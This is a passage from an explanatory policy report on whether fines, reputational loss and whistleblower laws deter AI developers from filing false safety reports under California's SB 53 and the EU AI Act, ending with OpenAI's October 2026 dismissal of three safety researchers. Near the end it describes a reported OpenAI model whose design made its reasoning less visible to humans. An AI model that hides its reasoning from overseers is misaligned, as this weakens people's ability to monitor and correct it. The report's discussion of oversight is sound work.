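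Risk assessments fall somewhere between the two, because they are opinions based on evidence. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an investor can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company didn't hold that opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission made the statement misleading. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that writes "we believe the risk is low" after running no relevant tests would have the same problem, but one that ran reasonable tests and misjudged the results probably would not.

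Consumer-protection and securities laws are much harder to apply to a false figure in a confidential report. If a developer understates the danger from its internal models in a quarterly summary to Cal OES, no consumer reads it and no investor trades on it. The same is true of a compute figure that a company gives only to the EU's AI Office. California could perhaps treat the false summary as an unlawful practice because it breaks SB 53, but this would add little to the $1 million penalty that large developers already risk.

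Securities law can apply indirectly if the company tells investors that it complies with its reporting duties. Knowingly filing false summaries would make that claim false, and investors could sue if the share price fell when the false filings were discovered. But someone would first have to discover them, and neither customers nor shareholders can see the summaries or the records behind them.

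## Are the penalties large enough for firms worth a trillion dollars?

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small, on its own, to deter a lie that would earn a company more than that. The EU's cap of 3% of turnover is far higher and could deter a lie worth $100 million, but only if the company thinks it has a good chance of getting caught. Companies caught lying usually lose much more than the fine, because customers and investors stop trusting them. That loss also depends on someone discovering the lie, and it seems to be small when the people harmed are neither customers nor investors.

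### Fines compared with valuations and revenue

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $1 million penalty is about 0.00006% of that. The EU's cap depends on revenue, and Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026).

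OpenAI raised money in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, is valued at $3.3 trillion, according to Bloomberg figures in Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026). Mistral, a French developer, is far smaller, and its valuation here dates from a September 2025 funding round.

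| Developer | Value | 2025 revenue | $1 million as a share of value | Highest EU fine in 2026 | EU fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.00006% | $138 million | 0.008% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | About $13 billion | 0.00008% | About $390 million | 0.03% |
| Alphabet | $3.3 trillion | About $400 billion | 0.00003% | About $12 billion | 0.4% |
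| Mistral | €11.7 billion | Under €500 million | No penalty | €15 million | 0.1% |

California's penalty does not apply to Mistral because its revenue is below the state's threshold for large developers. In the EU, Mistral's maximum is the fixed €15 million, which replaces the 3% cap for any company with turnover below €500 million. The figure for Alphabet assumes the Commission would count the whole group's turnover, not just that of the part that makes AI models.

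As a share of company value, the maximum EU fine for Alphabet is more than 40 times the maximum for Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's value comes from revenue that investors expect in the future, whereas the European Commission's text of Article 101 bases the cap on turnover "in the preceding financial year". Anthropic is growing so fast that the previous year's figure is badly out of date. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). At that rate, it takes in the EU maximum of $138 million in about 18 hours and California's maximum of $1 million in about eight minutes.

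A slow case could cost a growing company much more than a quick one, because the cap on the fine may rise with the company's revenue. In competition cases, the Commission bases the cap on turnover in the year before its decision, not the year before the offence. If it reads the AI Act the same way, a false answer from 2026 that leads to a fine in 2028 would have a cap based on 2027 revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, which would raise the cap to about $2 billion.

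California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), part of SB 53, sets a fixed maximum penalty that does not depend on the company's size or what it gained from the violation.

### How large a fine has to be

Whether a fine deters a company from lying depends on whether the particular lie would make money, given the chance of being caught. Comparing the fine with the company's valuation shows only how little the company would notice the payment, because a valuation reflects everything investors expect the company to earn, and most of that doesn't depend on any single report. A trillion-dollar company has no reason to risk a $1 million fine to save $50,000 of paperwork if it expects to be caught more than one time in 20. A startup worth $20 million might risk the same fine, which is 5% of its value, for a lie that would win it a $100 million contract.

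A developer's size still matters indirectly. A large developer earns more from each week that a new model is on sale, so it gains more from a lie that avoids a delay. And a small company may be unable to pay a very large fine, so raising the fine beyond what it can pay has no effect.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in 1968. Becker treated breaking the law as a decision like any other, in which a person weighs the profit against the chance and size of the punishment, as de Batz and Kočenda (2023) explain in *Financial Crime and Punishment*. On this view, lying does not pay when

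p × (F + R) ≥ G

Here p is the probability of detection, F is the fine, R is everything else the company loses if caught, and G is what it gains from the lie. Suppose the company gains $100 million and, if caught, loses only the fine.

| Fine | Comparable legal maximum | Detection probability needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California, for one violation | None is high enough |
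| $150 million | Slightly above the EU's 2026 cap for Anthropic | 67% |
| $1.5 billion | The EU's cap for a company with $50 billion in revenue | 7% |

The $1 million fine would not deter the company, because it would still be $99 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The largest fine is realistic for OpenAI if it keeps up its current sales for a year. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This figure is informal, and the Commission would use the company's actual turnover.

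But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If a developer with a $1.5 billion cap expects to pay about 20% of it, the same share Facebook paid over WhatsApp, the fine is $300 million and the probability of detection needed to deter lying rises to 33%. If it expects to pay 5%, as General Electric did, the fine is $75 million. That is less than the gain, so lying is profitable even if the company is sure to be caught.

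Delay weakens fines too. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would treat a $150 million fine due in five years as a cost of about $93 million today, which is also less than the gain.

A court can make a fine more effective by also taking away the profit, as California's attorney general has asked a judge to do in the case against OpenAI. A company caught in a lie that earned it $100 million would then lose that money on top of the $150 million fine, and the chance of detection needed to deter the lie would fall from 67% to 40%. Taking away the profit alone would not be enough, because a company with any chance of escaping detection would have nothing to lose by lying. The federal rule that allows a criminal fine of twice the gain deters a lie of any size, but only if the company expects to be caught at least half the time.

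Nobody knows how likely it is that an AI developer's false report would be detected. For accounting fraud, estimates of the chance of detection range from about 3.5% to 25%. If the chance were similar for AI developers' reports, deterring a lie that gains a firm $100 million would take total losses of $400 million at the higher estimate and about $2.9 billion at the lower one.

Becker's condition describes a company that knows it is lying. But a report can also be wrong because its author doesn't know what another team did. In that case the company hasn't weighed the gain from lying against the penalty, and the fine has to be large enough to make checking its own facts worthwhile. Suppose internal checks cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of a serious false statement from 10% to 2%. They are worth paying for only if the expected penalty for a false statement is at least $62.5 million.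 With a fine at the EU's 2026 cap for Anthropic, the probability of detection would have to be at least about 45%. California's penalty is too small to justify the checks even if detection were certain.

### What a company could gain

The gain from a false report is hard to estimate, so the figures here are rough illustrations. The most obvious gain is an earlier release. If tests show that a new model is more dangerous than expected, the developer's own framework may require weeks of extra work on safeguards, and a false result would let the developer skip that work.

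OpenAI's recent sales give some idea of what those weeks are worth. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Huxiu reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. The increase was therefore about $3.3 billion, or $256 million a week. If a new model accounted for a third of that increase, and half of that revenue remained after the cost of running the model, each week on sale would be worth about $43 million. Releasing the model a little over two weeks early would earn the company $100 million.

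A lie that avoids delaying a release could also earn the company almost nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and its annualised revenue at the end of the month was about the same as two months earlier. Customers who have to wait for a model may also buy it later, so a delay would only postpone the revenue. But the company has to decide whether to lie before it knows how well the model will sell, so the revenue it hopes for matters more than the eventual result.

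Avoiding regulatory duties is probably worth less. A developer that understated its training compute to stay below the EU's threshold for systemic risk would save on risk assessments, security and documentation. If that work took 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the developer would save $10 million a year. A fine at the EU's 2026 cap for Anthropic would deter that lie if the chance of detection were at least about 7%. California's $1 million penalty would still be too small, but it could deter a company from skipping a routine filing that costs $100,000 to prepare.

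A company could gain much more from a false safety claim just before it sells shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false claim raised the price of an offering that size by 1%, the company would collect an extra $813 million. But investors could then sue, and their losses might exceed the company's gain.

### What companies lose besides the fine

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) is the best-known measurement of these other losses. It covers all 585 cases of financial misreporting that US federal authorities brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies. Fines and investor settlements together averaged $23.5 million per company, but on average the companies lost 38% of their market value as news of the misconduct came out.

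Some of that fall only corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. To separate the losses, Karpoff and colleagues added up how much each company's shares fell on the days when news about the case appeared. They then subtracted the fines and settlements, and an estimate of how much the false accounts had raised the company's value. They treated the rest as lost reputation, meaning the future cost of worse terms from customers, suppliers and lenders.

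Legal penalties accounted for about 9% of the total loss, the correction of the inflated value for about 25%, and damage to reputation for about 67%. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

This method's weakness is that it counts any loss the researchers failed to measure as lost reputation. Part of the loss might come from the time managers spent on the investigation, for example, or from investors realising that the business had worse prospects than they thought. For 47 of the companies, the researchers estimated the inflated value in two ways. Reputation made up 47% of the loss under one and 72% under the other. The researchers based their main result on the method that gives the lower share. Even so, the estimate that lost reputation costs firms over 7.5 times as much as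 legal penalties is less precise than it looks.

Later research suggests that published studies as a whole exaggerate how strongly markets react. De Batz and Kočenda combined 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices respond when a listed company's financial crime becomes public. The average fall was 4.8% over the few days around the news. But journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 2.1%. The correction is proportionally larger for the average daily fall, which shrinks from 1.8% to 0.5%.

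The 38% adds up the falls after several announcements in cases serious enough for federal action, while the later figures cover a few days around a single event, so they do not directly contradict each other. Even a 2.1% fall would take about $37 billion off Anthropic's value, more than 250 times its highest possible EU fine in 2026.

But a false AI report might not cause a fall like that. Investors use a company's accounts to work out what it is worth, so false accounts make them doubt the whole valuation. A training compute figure that is 25% too low probably wouldn't have that effect. De Batz and Kočenda note that accounting fraud causes the strongest reactions of any corporate misconduct, while studies of environmental violations have found small or statistically insignificant reactions.

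### Who the lie harms

British evidence offers a likely explanation for the difference. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines how share prices responded when UK financial regulators penalised a company. The effect is easier to measure in Britain, where a single announcement reveals both the misconduct and the fine, than in the United States, where news comes out in stages. The paper found that reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors.

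Misconduct that harmed third parties, people who did no business with the company, caused no such loss. In an earlier version of the study, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that share prices may even have risen slightly after these fines. Customers who weren't cheated have little reason to leave, and investors may be relieved that the case is over. The researchers concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because customers and investors won't punish it.

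Customers may leave an AI developer that lies about how well it protects their data. But if it lies about whether its model helps people make a pathogen, most of the potential victims are people who have never bought anything from it. The false statements that worry governments most are often of this second kind, so a developer's concern for its reputation may give the public the least protection from the most dangerous lies.

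OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. The company disclosed its role in July 2026, and its revenue still grew by about half in that quarter. When growth stopped in the autumn, Forlini and Landymore both blamed a disappointing model, not the break-in. This is weak evidence about lying, because OpenAI admitted its role voluntarily and a popular new model was raising its sales. But it suggests that most customers will put up with a safety failure that harmed someone else.

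Customers can leave quickly. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of spending through the channel that software developers use to buy access to models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. A company that makes a false claim about a model's quality might therefore lose a lot of sales.

AI companies treat reputation as valuable. Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But companies include long lists of risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the loss might be.

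### Orders, lost sales and personal liability

A court order can cost a company more than a fine, depending on what it stops the company from doing. Most of the orders in Karpoff and colleagues' cases barred companies from breaking the law again, and the researchers thought these cost very little. An order that kept a model off the market would cost more. If an order like the one the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026 stopped a fifth of the company's sales, Anthropic would lose about $37 million a day in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Within four days, the loss would exceed its maximum EU fine for 2026.

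The European Commission can order a model off the market, which makes its threats more serious than the 3% cap on fines suggests. But officials might hesitate to do that over one false figure if many European businesses rely on the model, and a company may count on that hesitation.

The penalties in SB 53 and Article 101 fall on companies, but individual people decide whether to lie. An executive who owns 0.1% of a $1.75 trillion company gains $17.5 million if its shares rise by 1%, while other shareholders pay almost all of any fine. The executive may therefore still expect to gain from lying even when the penalty is large enough that the company should expect to lose money.

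*Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) compared what executives gained and lost in serious accounting cases in the United States between 2003 and 2015. It drew on SEC cases, investor lawsuits, and account corrections that made share prices fall sharply. The gains included bonuses and profits from selling shares at inflated prices. The losses included fines, lost pay and the fall in value of the executives' remaining shares.

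On average, the executives gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million, but about 26% came out ahead even though the misconduct was discovered. That share was 32% in cases that involved only a correction and under 3% in those the SEC pursued, so official enforcement seems to make a large difference. Using Becker's reasoning, Amiram and colleagues calculated that just over half of the executives would have expected to profit if the probability of detection were 25%, and 78% if it were 5%.

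Many of these figures rest on the researchers' judgement, and some executives in the cases that involved only a correction may have done nothing dishonest. The study also leaves out executives under criminal investigation, because the researchers couldn't put a monetary value on prison. It therefore shows how poorly financial losses alone deter some executives, but provides little evidence about the deterrent effect of the five-year sentence for lying to the US government. Prison has an advantage as a deterrent because a company can't take the punishment for its staff.

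### Are small fines enough?

If companies lose far more in reputation than in fines, legislators might reasonably leave the fines small. Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a lie but lose $2 billion in reputation if caught. A 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter it, whether the fine is $1 million or nothing. Karpoff and colleagues thought their results strengthened the case against the tougher penalties that Congress introduced in 2002, because companies were already paying heavily for false accounts.

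Public exposure may matter more than the official penalty. De Batz and Kočenda found that share prices fell especially sharply after allegations. Announcing a well-supported lawsuit might therefore cause most of the damage to a company, long before a court sets a penalty.

But a company loses its reputation only if someone exposes the lie, so this loss depends on detection just as a fine does. If only one false report in 100 comes to light, a $2 billion reputational loss has an expected cost of $20 million, and a lie worth $100 million is still profitable on average. Karpoff and colleagues, who studied only companies that were caught, similarly said they could not make strong claims about the right size for legal penalties without knowing how many companies escaped.

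If a regulator finds a false sentence in a developer's confidential summary and settles the matter privately, customers and investors never hear about it, so the fine is all the company loses. Legislators can set the size of a fine but have little control over how customers react. Larger fines are therefore most useful for confidential reports and for lies that endanger third parties, because customers and investors are least likely to punish the company in those cases.

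### When higher fines make reports worse

Under Becker's condition, larger fines and better detection seem interchangeable. A $1.5 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $150 million fine with certain detection. Raising fines is cheaper than improving detection, but very large fines can also discourage honest companies from reporting anything precise.

Suppose a developer publishes 50 test results, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error that a court would punish as negligent. The expected cost of publishing all 50 is $50,000 if the fine is $1 million, and $75 million if the fine is $1.5 billion. With the larger fine, a sensible company would publish only what the law requires, in the vaguest terms the law allows.

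Wan's transparency scores show that developers were already disclosing less before any of these fines were available, so fear of penalties isn't the only reason for the decline. That fear could still reduce disclosure further, especially voluntary disclosures such as Anthropic's account of its models' unintended actions on real websites.

The law can limit this effect by requiring specific figures and punishing a missing figure as heavily as a false one. It can also reserve the largest fines for deliberate lies and protect companies that state their method and margin of error.

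A very high fine for every falsehood also gives a company less reason to stop lying once it has started. A company that already faces the maximum fine for one false answer risks nothing more by giving another to protect the first, unless the law punishes the second one separately.

### Lower penalties for companies that correct themselves

Regulators can learn about more false figures by reducing the fines for companies that admit them. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell concluded that someone who confesses should pay slightly less than they would expect to pay, on average, if they stayed silent.

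A developer that has already lied and faces a $150 million fine with a 20% chance of being caught has an expected penalty of $30 million. If it can confess and pay $29 million instead, it should. The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer considering a lie still expects to pay about the same amount. The regulator gets the correct figure and saves the cost of an investigation.

The discount for confessing doesn't make up for penalties that are too low. If the lie earned $100 million, the developer comes out about $70 million ahead whether it confesses or stays silent.

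Reputation also makes confessing less attractive than Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies. Suppose the same developer would also suffer $500 million in reputational damage if caught. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $130 million, which is a 20% chance of losing $650 million from the fine and the reputational damage together. A public confession might halve the reputational damage, but the developer would then be certain to lose $250 million, so it would stay silent even if the regulator waived the whole fine.

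A regulator could avoid this by accepting corrections in private. That would work well for a confidential summary, because everyone it misled would see the correction, but poorly for a system card, because the public would go on relying on the false version.

Regulators should be more lenient with a company that finds an innocent mistake in its own report, because fining it for admitting the error could discourage it from looking for others. They could give it a reason to keep checking by imposing no fine for an honest error that it corrects promptly and a large fine for one that it finds and hides. Neither SB 53's penalty section nor Article 101 promises such a discount. Article 101 does require the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted, which should help a company that corrects itself quickly. But the company may still have to pay, as TikTok and OnlyFans did in the UK.

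If a company can get a reduced penalty for confessing to a deliberate lie at any time before a formal investigation begins, it can lie, wait until a journalist calls or a regulator asks an awkward question, and only then confess. In cartel cases, the European Commission deals with this by giving full immunity only to the first member that comes forward, so each has to worry that another will confess sooner. An AI developer that lies about its own model has no partner that might confess first, but it may have employees who know the truth and could report it before the company does.

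## Who inside an AI company can report a false figure, and how are they protected?

Any employee of a frontier developer in California can report a false safety claim to a manager or a government agency, and the company breaks the law if it punishes them for it. This protection generally excludes contractors, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups. The second limit matters in the best-known recent case, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, because much of that dispute is about what they told outsiders.

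### An engineer finds a wrong number

Suppose Dana tests models for a large developer in San Francisco. The company reports in its new system card that its model helped novices complete 12% of the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. Dana ran the last round of tests and remembers a result of 31%. The company's safety framework calls for extra safeguards above 25%.

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on reporting and frameworks, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a materially false figure about catastrophic risk can rely on the first ground, because those rules ban such statements, and doesn't have to show that the model could kill or injure more than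 50 people.

SB 53 would protect Dana's report even if it turned out to be wrong, as long as Dana's belief was reasonable given what Dana had seen. For example, a colleague might have found a grading error, rerun the test and got 12%. This protection matters because, under SB 53's good-faith exception, whether the company broke the law depends partly on what the card's authors knew, which Dana can't see.

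If the wrong number were a coding score, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply. Dana could instead rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal law. Reporting a false score in an advertisement might be protected, since misleading advertising is illegal, but reporting a sloppy chart that breaks no law would not be.

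### Whom Dana can tell

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a safety colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Section 1102.5 also protects disclosures to any other government agency, so an employee could report to Cal OES, which receives the company's confidential summaries.

Neither law lists journalists, social media or outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

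Dana's obvious first step is to tell a manager, and doing so changes the company's legal position. If executives leave the 12% figure in place after Dana's warning, or repeat it in the next quarterly summary, they will struggle to argue that they made the statement in good faith. A dated email from Dana could be the evidence a prosecutor needs, which could also make a nervous manager wish Dana had never written it.

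Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A person needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. The company must update that person monthly on its investigation. At least quarterly, it must also tell its officers and directors about reports and its responses, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

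Because the standards differ, an employee could use the anonymous channel in good faith on a hunch, but might have no claim for retaliation if the company identified and fired them, because a hunch isn't reasonable cause. Dana, who ran the tests, is more likely to meet that standard.

### If the company fires Dana

Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone. Under SB 53, Dana has to show that the report was more likely than not "a contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed Dana anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

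The company might meet that standard if Dana had missed deadlines for a year and it had already begun a formal process, but probably not if the first complaint about Dana's work appeared a week after the report.

Dana can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

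Lawyers disagree about what else Dana could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages for any harm suffered, along with injunctions and legal fees. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and sets no proper time limit for suing. The new chapter mentions fees and injunctions but not damages. That omission shouldn't hurt Dana much, because an employee who reports a violation of law can also sue under section 1102.5, but it matters more for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

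### Colleagues and contractors

SB 53's own protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Dana almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who runs the computing cluster might not.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to settle whom the phrase covers. It could cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or it might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk.

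This uncertainty matters less for a false figure, because SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of it under section 1102.5. The cluster engineer who knows that the company misstated a risk can therefore go to a manager or the attorney general with much the same protection as Dana. The engineer may lack access to the anonymous channel, and protection for warning about a catastrophic danger that isn't illegal.

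Contractors have less protection. The July 2025 version of the bill covered them, but the California Assembly's September analysis lists their removal among the late changes. This gap matters because AI companies often use contractors to run safety tests and to attack the companies' own models to find weaknesses, so contractors are some of the people most likely to spot a false result.

A contractor might still argue in court that they were legally an employee. California presumes that workers are employees unless their work falls outside the company's usual business and other conditions are met. A tester who has spent two years working full-time for one developer would have a decent case. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their suppliers' contracts too, since state law defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers.

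That argument wouldn't help an independent evaluation firm. If a firm tested a model, saw its result misquoted in the system card and told the attorney general, SB 53 wouldn't stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the law's dense wording makes its protection look broader than it is, because the fine print leaves out many job roles and circumstances. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the legislator who sponsored the law later told an audience he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

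The Institute for Law & AI adds that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other SB 53 violations. That amount would be negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The institute also objects to the law's definition of catastrophic risk, under which an employee who warns of 49 expected deaths is protected only if the company is also breaking a law.

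But the institute also thinks SB 53 helps employees who want to correct a false statement. Before the law, a misleading claim about a safety framework was often not clearly illegal, so reporting it might not have counted as whistleblowing. Now such a claim is a violation, and every employee can report it. A lawsuit could also cost the company more than the fine. If Dana lost $3 million in shares because of a dismissal, Dana could sue for that amount.

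"Illusion" therefore seems too strong a word for the protection of an employee who reports a false figure, but it is fair for contractors and for employees outside the safety team who want to warn about a danger that breaks no law. Some evidence of how the law works in practice should come soon, because the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year from 2027.

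### What would change in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than California's law does. It sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law, and the AI Act extends them to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The rules protect current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders, as well as relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's omission of family members could discourage whistleblowers in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

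A European whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report to the authorities without first reporting to the company. They can also go public if the authorities do nothing within three months, or six in some cases, or if the whistleblower reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. If the employer then harms them, courts presume the harm was retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

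The AI Office launched its own reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language, and an encrypted inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Someone who has read internal test results could use it to tell the office which document to request. This would help with the European Commission's main weakness, which is that it must trust providers to hand over the right records.

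Dana would still face two problems. The first is that a false number in a public system card may not itself breach the AI Act. The second is that Dana works in San Francisco. Dana could still use the tool from there, but the directive's protections operate through European employment law, so they would protect a colleague in Dublin far more.

### The federal bill

No US federal law specifically protects people who report problems at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to change this. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the bill would protect staff who report a violation of law or warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades,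 and courts have not required them to show that a catastrophe was likely.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This version also protects contractors. The Great American AI Act, the House draft that would override state AI laws, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues note that the proposals would also bar companies from making staff agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of public view.

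Congress did not appear to have passed any of them by early December 2026. The amendment has the best chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but negotiators can drop an amendment at any point before the final vote.

The "substantial and specific" standard would help someone like Dana whose company is outside California, or whose warning concerns a danger below SB 53's threshold. It would add less protection for reporting an error that poses no obvious danger. An employee who knows that the company reported 9×10²⁵ operations instead of 1.2×10²⁶ would probably have to show that the false figure broke a federal law. That would be easy if the company knew the figure was wrong when it gave it to a federal agency.

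### Which laws pay whistleblowers

SB 53 and the EU directive do not provide rewards for whistleblowers, and the federal bill would not either. A whistleblower can be paid only if the false figure also breaks certain older laws. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions above $1 million. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that cheated the federal government out of money and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. A developer that won a defence contract with a false test result could face such a case.

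| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell outside the company | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, or catastrophic danger | Attorney general, federal authorities | None |
| Section 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of any law | Any government agency | None |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Authorities, and sometimes the public | None |
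| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | Violations of federal law, or substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities and Congress | None |
| SEC programme | Employees who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | 10–30% of the money collected |

Anthropic's stock-market listing gives its staff one more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. OpenAI was still private in early December, so its employees would generally have to report to the SEC to get federal protection.

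Adding whistleblower rewards to SB 53 would achieve little unless legislators also raised its penalties. A reward of 30 percent of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. By comparison, 10 percent of the EU's maximum fine for Anthropic in 2026 would be about $14 million.

### From exit agreements to published policies

Most of these protections are new, and employees at OpenAI helped create the demand for them. Until 2024 the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

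In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

In a letter reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, the signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

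SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel that reaches the board. It has no equivalent of the independent body and doesn't grant the right to go public.

Companies have also written their own policies. OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The EU's code of practice has since encouraged others to follow. Its signs of a healthy company culture include informing staff about such a policy every year and not retaliating against people who tell the AI Office about serious risks.

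A published whistleblowing policy helps employees because they can have a lawyer read it before they say anything to their employer. Outsiders can tell little from the policy about how the company behaves when someone uses it, and they usually find out only from a dispute.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, traces the case to a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to the article, Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company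 suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not detail what the researchers had shared.

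The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they kept within the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak was a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.
- Balesni was negotiating a commitment between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Balesni reports being told that OpenAI had lost trust "because I was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
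- Wang accidentally opened an executive's email, which was still accessible because of an IT error, and says she reported this within minutes.

The last two accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would show whose version is right.

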